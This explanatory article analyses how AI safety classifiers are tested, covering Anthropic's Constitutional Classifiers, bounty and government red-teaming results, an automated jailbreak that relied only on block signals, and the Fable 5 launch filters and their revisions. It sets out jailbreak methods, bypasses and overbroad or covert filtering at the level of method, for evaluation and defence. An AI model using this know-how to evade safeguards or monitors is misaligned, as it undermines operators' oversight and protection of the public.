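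Testing a filter with both informed attackers and outsiders shows how much its protection depends on secrecy. If informed attackers achieve 95% of their goals and outsiders 20%, the filter may be adequate for insults, since a leak of the list would do limited damage and the operator could then change it. It would be a poor safeguard against instructions for a nerve agent, because one informed attacker could be enough to cause serious harm. For such dangers, operators need to test with skilled attackers who have time to explore. Anthropic, for example, has paid people outside the company to attack its classifiers.

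A full-knowledge test of an exact word list has a nearly certain result, because anyone who can read the entries can usually avoid them. Tests with outsiders, who can't read the list, are more informative. If outsiders typically need two attempts to get a useful answer, the list will stop mainly people who don't try again. If they need fifty, or if rewording the request makes the answer much less useful, the list also hinders people who keep trying, at least until someone publishes the wording that worked.

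## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, tested on live traffic and by paid attackers

Anthropic has run its Constitutional Classifiers on live traffic with blocking turned off, and it has offered hundreds of people money to get past them. The classifiers are meant to stop its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are trained models, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of word lists, but an operator could test a word list in much the same way.

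Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a novice trying to build such a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic therefore concentrates on stopping universal jailbreaks, which work on most or all questions in a subject. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the deployed safeguards don't aim to stop attacks that work on only a few questions. A filter can therefore do well in Anthropic's tests even if attackers get some harmful answers past it.

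### From written rules to a classifier

A "helpful-only" model, which was not trained to refuse harmful requests, turns the constitution's rules into synthetic requests and writes both harmful and harmless answers to each one. Another model removes any refusals, because they would make the labels wrong. Some examples are rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model writes new attacks based on descriptions of old ones.

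The training data also include ordinary harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues collected these from contractors, not from Claude's users, so the later test on users' conversations used unfamiliar data.

The output classifier has to judge an answer before it is complete, although each training label applies to a whole answer. An answer can also start harmlessly and turn harmful halfway through. If $s_t$ is the classifier's estimate after $t$ tokens (words or parts of words), training compares the label with

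$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,s_t + \omega \max_{\tau\le t} s_\tau$$

where $\omega$ starts at 0 and rises to 1 during training. At the end, only the highest estimate so far counts. That matches how the service works, since it can't take back a decision to stop an answer. Starting with $\omega = 0$ keeps the early stages of training stable.

Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and chose the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within three limits. The classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and at most five points on OR-Bench, a public test of how often models refuse harmless requests. The false-positive rate on single WildChat requests could be at most 5%.

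### Nineteen more refusals in 5,000 conversations

Sharma and colleagues then tested the classifiers on 5,000 random conversations from free and paying Claude.ai users, none of which had been used to set the thresholds. The refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers than without them, a difference of 19 conversations.

On the web page announcing the paper, Sharma and colleagues describe the increase as not statistically significant, which doesn't mean it was zero. They calculated a separate margin of error for each version of Claude, as if the two had answered different conversations. Both versions probably answered the same 5,000 conversations, in which case counting the conversations where the outcome changed would be more informative. If the classifiers caused all 19 extra refusals and no others, the 95% interval for the increase would be about 0.23 to 0.59 percentage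 points, which excludes zero.

The best-known attack results from that paper come from a different system, a prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. In the first bounty, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get the prototype to answer ten questions about weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. Because the prototype refused so much traffic, the bounty mainly showed that a filter too strict to deploy is hard to break.

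The classifiers behind the 0.38-point figure covered only chemical weapons. An improved version with the broader rules from the bounty had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic. Sharma and colleagues tested the chemical-weapons version on 10,000 synthetic attacks that did not adapt to the classifiers. It cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of the classifiers designed to block questions about chemical weapons. Over seven days, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions. Nobody got the model to answer all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their attacks universal and another borderline.

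Anthropic estimates that each of the four spent at least 33 hours on it, and that they averaged 50. It warns that the classifiers it deployed later were smaller and had a lower target for false positives, so they could be easier to break. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes another bounty, which the company opened on an updated version before deploying it.

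### A cheap check followed by an expensive one

Further attacks got past the separate classifiers for requests and answers because some harmful exchanges looked harmless to a classifier that read only one side. These bypasses also made Claude less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one bypass and to 32.3% under another.

In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues presented a replacement in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, whose lead authors were Hoagy Cunningham and Jerry Wei. The new system uses an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. This classifier took 50% more computing than the separate classifiers, so the team added a first check that needs less.

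In the final version, the cheap check is a linear probe. While Claude writes an answer, it computes thousands of internal numbers for each token. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results, which costs almost nothing. It also averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token doesn't trigger it. If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

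$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

A false alarm from the probe uses only some extra computing, because the second stage can still clear the request. The probe can therefore use a low threshold, and it has to, because a harmful exchange that it misses never reaches the second stage. The final system needs about 3.5% of the extra computing that the separate classifiers needed.

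### A month in log-only mode

Anthropic ran this system in shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries, so the second stage cleared roughly 109 of every 110 exchanges it received. At those rates, the invented service would send 55,000 of its 1,000,000 daily requests to the second stage and flag 500.

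Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Sharma and colleagues define it as the share of all queries flagged, which would include any correct flags. The figure is still a useful upper limit on the share of traffic wrongly flagged, but it doesn't show how many flags were correct. In the invented service, a filter that flagged 500 requests would have a precision of only 20%, even if it caught all 100 harmful ones. The paper reports no review of a sample of the flags.

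Anthropic also presents the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38%, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals over an unguarded model on 5,000 conversations, under rules that covered only chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the share of queries flagged over a month, with different rules and a different model.

In a closer comparison, Sharma and colleagues' version of the separate classifiers refused 0.073% of production traffic. The final system refused 0.05%, about a third less, but still more than the exchange classifier alone (0.038%) or an earlier two-stage system (0.036%). Some of these differences may come from changes in Claude's users, because the measurements cover different periods. The final system improved much more on cost than on refusal rate.

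Scientists probably face a higher rate than this average. Sharma and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers it was compared with, but didn't report the rates. In 2025, the increase in false positives was also more noticeable on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

### How well WildChat predicted live traffic

Before deploying the three earlier systems, the team set their thresholds to give a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. The production figures come from the first week after each deployment.

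| System | Refusal rate set on WildChat | Refusal rate in production |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 0.1% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.1% | 0.038% |
| Earlier two-stage system | 0.1% for the second stage alone | 0.036% |

The refusal rate estimated from WildChat was 1.4 to 2.8 times the real rate. For the invented service, the estimate would have been 1,000 flags a day, while the real number would have been between 360 and 730. That is close enough to choose a starting threshold, and an overestimate is the more cautious error when the concern is refusing too many users.

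The refusal rate on WildChat doesn't predict the production rate accurately enough to replace a log-only trial. The separate classifiers and the exchange classifier had the same refusal rate on WildChat, but in production one refused almost twice as often as the other. An operator therefore couldn't work out a correction from one filter and apply it to the next. The figure for the two-stage system is less directly comparable, because the first stage can only reduce the number of flags.

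Whether WildChat overestimates or underestimates refusals may also depend on the users. People whose conversations end up in a public collection may test a chatbot's limits more often than people who use one at work, which would make WildChat overestimate refusals. It could underestimate them for a company that sells an assistant to chemical manufacturers, because those customers would ask about hazardous substances every day.

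An operator who follows this method should also check how many flagged conversations the threshold is based on. At a flag rate of 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 conversations would contain only about ten. Ten flags are compatible with a true rate on WildChat of 0.05% to 0.18%, and the rate on the operator's own traffic may differ from the rate on WildChat.

### What the bounty hunters found

The attackers in the 2026 paper had to find one strategy that worked across eight target questions, all related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The largest reward was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign.

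Language models graded each attacker's answer against a rubric, a checklist of important details they had compiled from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded model's. Sharma and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it produced passing answers to more than five of the eight questions. They divide the number of these vulnerabilities by the number of queries sent, because some systems faced far more attacks than others.

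The interval for each rate comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. If the expected number of findings is $\mu$, the chance of exactly $k$ is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}$$

The attackers found one vulnerability in the final system. The upper end of the 95% interval is $\mu = 5.57$, at which they would find one or none 2.5% of the time. The lower end is $\mu = 0.025$, at which they would find one or more 2.5% of the time. Dividing both by 198,000 queries gives the interval in the last row.

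| System | High-risk findings | Queries | Findings per 100,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 1.00 to 3.20 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.88 | 0.11 to 3.20 |
| Earlier two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.29 to 2.05 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.01 to 2.81 |

The final system's measured rate is less than a third of the separate classifiers' rate. Their intervals mostly overlap, but that doesn't settle whether the rates differ. Attackers found 14 vulnerabilities in the two systems, only one of them in the final system, which received 22% of the queries. If both systems were equally easy to break, one or none of the 14 would be in the final system about 15% of the time.

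The evidence that the final system is harder to break than the earlier two-stage system is even weaker. By the same method, a result at least this favourable to the final system would occur about half the time by chance. There is moderate evidence that reading requests and answers together makes a system harder to break. The three systems that do this had eight findings in 993,000 queries combined. If they were no harder to break than the separate classifiers, a gap at least this large in their favour would occur about 4.5% of the time.

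Even these calculations are generous, because they assume every query is an independent attempt. An attacker may send thousands of queries while refining one idea, and several findings may come from the same person. If the 13 findings against the separate classifiers came from only four distinct ideas, the interval for new ideas would run from 0.16 to 1.47 per 100,000 queries, much lower than the one in the table. Counting by person or by idea would better show how much the attackers explored.

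The count of queries may also leave out people who quickly found a working bypass. It includes only people who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude those using the free access for something else, but someone who finds a bypass early may have few refusals afterwards.

For the two later systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave attackers practice questions with their rubrics. Better pay and more help should lead to more findings, and harder questions to fewer, so it is difficult to say which systems the changes favoured. The classifiers were also guarding different versions of Claude. Randomly assigning attackers to either an old or a new system would have avoided much of this uncertainty.

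Effort can also be measured in hours instead of queries. The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and the single finding took 30 hours. Sharma and colleagues point out that no other system's first finding took as long. But the fastest of 13 findings will usually be faster than a single finding even if both systems are equally hard to break, so this comparison also favours the system that people attacked least.

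### What counts as a success

Half the detail of an unguarded answer may be worth much less than half as much to someone trying to make a weapon. In their 2025 paper, Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process in which every step has to succeed. They assume a 95% chance of completing a step with full detail and a 50% chance with half the detail. Their best attacker got full detail on six of ten questions, so they assume full detail 60% of the time and half detail otherwise. The average chance per step is then

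$$0.6\times0.95 + 0.4\times0.5 = 0.77$$

compared with 0.95 for someone using an unguarded model. Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing is lower by a factor of $(0.95/0.77)^{50}$, or about 36,000. Sharma and colleagues' own simulation put the reduction at about 100,000.

The result depends heavily on assuming that nobody can recover from a mistake. If people could try each step twice with the same odds each time, their chance of success per step would be 94.7% with the classifiers and 99.75% without them. The classifiers would then reduce the chance of completing all 50 steps only about 13-fold. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real people could probably recover from some errors by asking more questions, and they offer the model only as an illustration.

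Attackers could also exploit the automated grading instead of the filter. In the first bounty, many of the best reports succeeded by making the question more innocent or by producing very long answers that happened to mention items in the rubric. In the public demonstration, the grading model refused to grade about 1% of submissions. Anthropic calculated that regrading would have changed the result for 0.26% of all submissions.

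One report in the first bounty seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software fault. The service had kept sending up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. An operator who tested only the classifier would have missed the fault. A word list can fail in a similar way if the live service skips a step that the test software performs, such as converting capitals to lowercase.

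### Seven thousand stored attacks

Sharma and colleagues couldn't hold a new bounty for every design change, so they compared designs for the 2026 system on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. They used only exchanges from people whose work had never been used to train a classifier. Arango and colleagues split their hate speech data by user in the same way. The best probe let through about 1.4% of these red-teaming attacks.

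Anthropic's researchers made one clear mistake with this data. When they combined two classifiers, they chose the weights that gave the lowest attack success rate on the test exchanges. Arp and colleagues recommend choosing such weights on separate data. The effect is probably small, because the researchers adjusted only one number for each pair, and equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier. The final system's weights, 0.55 and 0.45, are also close to equal.

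The researchers compared ways of training and smoothing the probe on the same exchanges, which may also have made the 1.4% look slightly better. They counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged the answer at any point, even after the harmful part. In an earlier check, the 2025 system stopped the answer too late in 1.17% of 10,000 attacks.

A larger problem is that nobody wrote these attacks to beat the probe. The attackers had probably been working against ordinary classifiers, so the stored attacks likely exploit those classifiers' weaknesses better than the probe's. Sharma and colleagues found that the probe tended to make different mistakes from the other classifiers, which is why combining them helped. Some of that advantage may disappear once attackers look for the probe's weaknesses. The bounty on the final system was a fairer test because people attacked the complete design.

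### Experts and government testers

Bounty hunters may not be the most capable attackers. According to a footnote in the 2026 paper, expert red-teamers outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage system, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

That should affect confidence in the final system's bounty result. In another version of the paper's abstract, Sharma and colleagues present the earlier two-stage system as the one ready for production. They report that no attack got it to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's, which is also their main claim for the final system. That was true in the bounty, but experts found universal jailbreaks in a separate test. The final system received about a third as many bounty queries, and the paper reports no separate expert test of it.

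Government testers have also broken several versions of the classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute tested them on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after deployment, and found universal jailbreaks. One of these led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack.

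These testers had more help than an ordinary attacker would. Anthropic gave them unprotected models, internal documents and the classifiers' scores. The test was close to the full-knowledge test that Athalye and colleagues call for, so its results don't show how often outsiders would succeed.

UK AISI's later paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated attack that relied on much less information, using only whether the classifiers had blocked each request. Answers to a set of harmful biology questions were scored by how many specific technical details they contained. The attack raised the average score from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% when the researchers also improved how they prompted the model. It worked on questions that were not used to develop it, and Anthropic confirmed that it would have counted as universal in its bounty.

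The attack cost about $330 and took 660,000 queries, nearly as many as bounty hunters sent to the separate classifiers. That price excludes the months UK AISI spent developing the method, which a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce even with the institute's help. The attack also used accounts exempt from bans. On an ordinary account, repeated flags would probably have ended it early.

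Tests of several companies' models, rather than these classifiers in particular, had similar results. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that UK AISI had found a way past every system it tested, although the time needed for some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours in six months.

UK AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests, because better classifiers alone may not stop an attack that adapts after each refusal. Anthropic and OpenAI have both added measures against this particular attack. A bounty that gives participants unlimited access and never suspends them can't test monitoring across requests.

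## Claude Fable 5's filters after launch

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a much more capable model in two forms, with a much broader set of classifiers. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend critical software, with the cybersecurity filters lifted. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice.

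This fallback makes sense only if the older model can't do the same damage. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. It could still answer most harmless ones, so users whose requests were flagged by mistake usually still got an answer, though a somewhat worse one. According to Anthropic's system card, developers who used Fable 5 through the company's API got a fallback only if they had arranged one. Otherwise, the API blocked the flagged request and returned a reason.

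The cybersecurity filter has the same two-stage design as Constitutional Classifiers++. Anthropic weighted the filter's training data towards long tasks in which the model uses tools, since those make large-scale abuse possible. In biology, Anthropic's older classifiers had blocked a narrow set of questions about weapons, while Fable 5's classifiers sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic accepted such broad filters to release the model sooner and warned users at launch that harmless requests would trigger them.

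### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the policy in terms of a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers are designed to block. Only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Widening the margin means lowering the classifier's threshold. The invented filter flags 0.5% of harmless requests and catches 90% of harmful ones. If the scores for harmless and harmful requests follow bell curves of equal spread, lowering the threshold by one standard deviation lets the filter catch about 99 of the day's 100 harmful requests instead of 90. It also flags about 57,000 harmless requests instead of 5,000, or roughly 5,800 more for each additional harmful request it catches. That may be reasonable when the harmful requests seek help with a biological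 weapon, particularly if most of the 57,000 harmless requests still get a decent answer from the older model.

The margin also gives some protection against bypasses. A user who slightly disguises a request may get past the classifier but reach only the harmless tasks just inside the boundary. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. More serious bypasses unlock one harmful behaviour, and the worst are universal jailbreaks.

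In early July, Anthropic published the four categories of cybersecurity work that Fable 5's classifiers are trained to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted people |
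| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow; a block is probably a false positive |

A deliberate margin makes false positives harder to define. If the rules cover nearly all of biology, a filter that flags a pupil's question about cell division has followed them, and a tester who labels requests by those rules will record the flag as correct even though the question was harmless. An operator with a large margin therefore needs to count the harmless requests that the filter flags as intended separately from those it flags because it misclassified them. Retraining can reduce the second count, but the first will stay high until the operator changes the rules or the threshold.

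### What the launch figures count

Anthropic published two very different estimates of how often the safeguards would affect people. The larger one, in the launch post, is that the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A session counts if it has at least one fallback, and it can contain many requests.

The post gives no rate per request, and its session figure is consistent with a wide range of rates. Suppose each session has 20 requests and 5% of sessions include a fallback. If each of those sessions has only one fallback, the rate per request is 0.25%. If the filter flags every request in them, as it might for a biologist, the rate is 5%. A service with 1,000,000 requests a day would have 2,500 fallbacks at the lower rate and 50,000 at the higher one. Neither percentage is comparable with the 0.05% from Anthropic's month in log-only mode, which counted queries and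 came from a filter with much narrower rules.

The smaller estimate, about 0.03% of traffic, is a forecast from the first version of the system card, which Willison (2026) quotes. It covers only a separate safeguard against requests to help build frontier AI models. Anthropic expected most of the affected traffic to come from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Judging by those two numbers, the safeguard seems to affect a few organisations heavily and most not at all. If 0.1% of organisations accounted for all the affected traffic and each sent an average amount, the safeguard would affect 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send far more than average, which would lower the share, but it would still be 3% at ten times the average volume.

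The system card also includes a rough measure of recall. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning known browser flaws into working attacks. Nobody was trying to evade the filter in these tests. The flag came after 27 turns on average, so a filter can catch nearly every attempt and still let through a good deal of preparatory work.

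### Attacks on the filters before launch

According to the launch post, an external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The system card says that participants spent almost all of those hours attacking Opus 4.8 behind a similar set of filters, in a public competition. They made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours, and found two bypasses, each for a single task. Only 2,000 submissions, in a private competition, targeted Fable 5 itself, and none succeeded.

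Anthropic lists further reasons for caution. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block. The probe reads a model's internal numbers, so it had to be trained separately for Opus 4.8, and a weakness in one version of the probe might not exist in the other.

Two other tests again show that results depend heavily on whether the attacker adapts. One of Anthropic's partners sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some wrapped in one of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none. UK AISI's testers wrote their own attacks against the launch version of the filters. Within a few hours, they had a bypass that got answers to single requests about finding and exploiting software flaws. About two days later, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, though not reliably through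 a long one. AISI cautions that these were interim results and that the time spent isn't a measure of how strong the filters are.

Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. It planned to update them quickly if someone published a universal jailbreak.

### A filter that users could not see

Unlike the others, the safeguard behind the 0.03% estimate would make Fable 5 answer less well, without switching to another model or showing a notice. It targeted requests about work such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. The system card listed three possible methods: rewriting the prompt, steering the model by adjusting its internal activity, and lightly retraining it.

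Anthropic's stated reason for the filter was that Claude could speed up developers who lacked adequate safeguards of their own. In an explanation Willison reproduces, Anthropic said a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said hiding the filter let it use a narrower one, which it could release quickly with very few false positives.

UK AISI's automated attack on the earlier classifiers required only knowing whether each request had been blocked, which a silent filter doesn't reveal. But an AI developer could recover some of that information by giving the same task to another model and comparing the results. Anthropic had also announced the filter in a public document, so the people most likely to probe it knew it existed.

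Hiding the filter also makes each mistake more harmful. A programmer who sees a fallback notice can rephrase the question or use another tool, but one who unknowingly receives a deliberately weakened answer may build on it or spend days looking for a fault in their own work. Users who don't know they were filtered can't appeal, so the operator loses one of its best sources of information about false positives. Nobody outside Anthropic could check the claim of "very few."

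Goldman (2026) collected reactions to the covert limits in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to a research tool in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Willison objected to a model that silently corrupts its answers in order to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

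Some critics objected to the restriction itself, and notifying users does not address that objection. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier AI research while hindering others, which would concentrate power without slowing the frontier. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that people applying AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help. His complaint fits the biology filter better than this one, whose stated targets were much narrower. But because this filter was hidden, researchers could not tell whether it affected their work.

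Anthropic reversed the decision within two days. It called its choice "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and made flagged requests fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. It also warned, in keeping with its original argument, that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

Anthropic could also have silently detected these requests without changing the answers, as in audit mode, and then reviewed the accounts that sent many of them. That would have hidden the filter's decisions from people probing it and spared users the degraded answers. But this approach would have been slower, and reading customers' AI research raises its own objections.

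### The Amazon report and the suspension

On 12 June, three days after launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says the bypass involved prompting the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how a vulnerability could be exploited.

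The order barred access by foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Wrong refusals are normally few and scattered across a service's users, but the suspension blocked every request to Fable 5 during that period.

Anthropic disputes that the bypass was dangerous. It found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. By this account, the researchers had reached only routine defensive work within the filters' safety margin. Anthropic has the most to gain from this account, although it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government.

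Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how many more. Its own table lists debugging as "benign", so the filter now flags more of what it was supposed to allow in order to stop something Anthropic considered low-risk. This is hard to justify as a trade between the two kinds of error, but it makes more sense if Anthropic accepted it to get the model back into use.

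### What 99% of one technique shows

The 99% is the recall on an attack that the classifier's developers had studied and trained against. It shows that the update worked as intended, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the classifier would catch someone who reaches the same result by another route. Peng and colleagues' retrained filters did worse against unseen versions of an attack than against familiar ones.

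The extra false positives include ordinary debugging, which a classifier that had learned only the wording in Amazon's report would have had little reason to flag. This classifier apparently learned something broader about the task, so it will probably catch some variants too. The number it would catch is unknown without a test.

For that test, people who did not help train the classifier could pursue the same goal with different framings, programming languages and kinds of software. If recall were 99% on the reported technique but 60% on the new attempts, the 99% would mainly measure memorization of that technique.

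Even with the original technique, a person who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once if 1% of attempts got through at random. Anthropic reports that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and flags on the other 99 attempts might expose the account.

Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, they agree that both versions are "extraordinarily strong". This is somewhat reassuring, but the assessment is second-hand, includes no error rate, and doesn't distinguish the new classifier from the one the Amazon researchers got past.

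### Eighty-five per cent fewer biology fallbacks

The next large revision went in the other direction. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, published on 7 August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

Anthropic rewrote the rules in the classifier's constitution and described harmless uses in much more detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In its testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

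The average false-positive rate fell greatly, but the people with the highest rates gained little. People asking about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology should notice the difference, as should doctors and nurses, but toxicologists will not. Requests about toxicology, virology and molecular design still fall back to another model, now the newer Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

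The announcement gives no figure for recall, the share of harmful requests the filter catches. Anthropic reports only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. A fall in fallbacks doesn't show recall, because it can include harmful requests that the filter now misses as well as harmless ones it no longer flags. If the old filter flagged 1,000 biology requests a day, 20 of them harmful, a new filter that flags 150 might still catch all 20, or only three if harmful and harmless flags fell by the same proportion. Total flags would fall by 85% in either case.

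An operator can tell these apart by having experts read a sample of the 850 requests that the new filter releases, as with the narrowed "kill a" pattern. Anthropic has the data for such a check because, since the launch of Fable 5, it has required customers to let it keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to find new bypasses and reduce false positives. It logs every time an employee looks at the data.

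### Scoring a bypass

The suspension showed that companies and governments had no common way to judge how serious a bypass is. On 30 June, Anthropic proposed four criteria, and within days it had turned them into a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Capability gain measures how much the bypass lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. Breadth is the number of different targets or offensive tasks the bypass works on. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. The four scores are added and converted to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. Assessors can raise the result, for instance if the bypass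 will take a long time to fix, but they can't lower it.

A bypass that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. A bypass that let a model discover the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been rated highly. The same behaviour today would score zero, because every scanner can detect the flaw.

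If every model tested could do what Fable 5 did, the capability gain was zero, and the bypass in the Amazon report rates CJS-0 on the draft scale, the level for findings with no severity. But the government had treated that bypass as grounds for export controls. Anthropic wrote the scale shortly after losing 19 days of sales to that decision, so its choice of deciding criterion deserves some suspicion.

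I still think the criterion is right, because blocking an answer that any other model will give protects almost nobody. The weakness is in how assessors apply it, since they can score only the outputs they have seen. A researcher who stops after finding five easy vulnerabilities hasn't shown that the technique fails on hard ones, so a low score is convincing only if someone has also tried the technique on those. Assessors also have to measure the baseline by running the same task on several other models, and that baseline will change whenever a competitor releases a new one.

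In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released the Jailbreak Rating Framework, which Tom's Hardware describes in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The framework's four components closely resemble Anthropic's, but each is scored from zero to three, and the overall rating runs from low to critical. As in Anthropic's framework, the capability gain score limits the overall rating. A capability gain score of three means that the bypassed model is about as capable in cyberattacks as one with no safeguards. The Forum stresses that a bypass with a score of zero can still be harmful, but falls under ordinary policies and security ratings.

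The scale is not yet final. The Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then. Both versions cover only cyberattacks, so a bypass of the biology filter has no agreed rating. Neither version measures how good a filter is, because both rate individual bypasses and don't indicate how many remain undiscovered.

### Access for verified professionals

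Much of what the filters block falls under Anthropic's category of high-risk dual use, which consists largely of tasks that security staff perform every week. Whether such a task is a crime depends on who is doing it and whether the system's owner agreed to it. A classifier can't determine that from the text, so Anthropic now bases part of the decision on checks of the customer.

Security professionals at a few organisations could use Mythos 5 from the start, and Anthropic directed others to an older model, Opus 4.8, through its Cyber Verification Program. Biologists waited longer for access. At launch, Anthropic expected some biomedical researchers to gain access to its strongest model within weeks, but its *Claude accelerates protein design*, which dates from after the summer release of Opus 5, still describes the access programme for scientists as a future plan.

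By mid-November both routes were open to applications. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites scientists to apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program and security teams through the Cyber Verification Program, which now covers several models. Verified biologists get safeguards that are more permissive for biology, not an unfiltered model. The page doesn't report how many applicants Anthropic accepts or how often verified accounts are misused, and readers would need both figures to judge whether the checks work.

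Verification will also change the filters' measured error rates. As penetration testers move to verified accounts, fewer legitimate security requests will reach Fable's public filter, so its fallback rate will fall and its precision will rise even if nobody changes the classifier.

### Later models and outside checks

Anthropic kept the two-form arrangement for its next models. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* presents the September release as a response to customers' complaints about price, data retention and safeguards. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the cyber filter on Opus 5, a less capable model than Fable 5, falls back less often than Fable 5's. One would expect this if Anthropic sets the margin according to how much harm someone could do by misusing the model.

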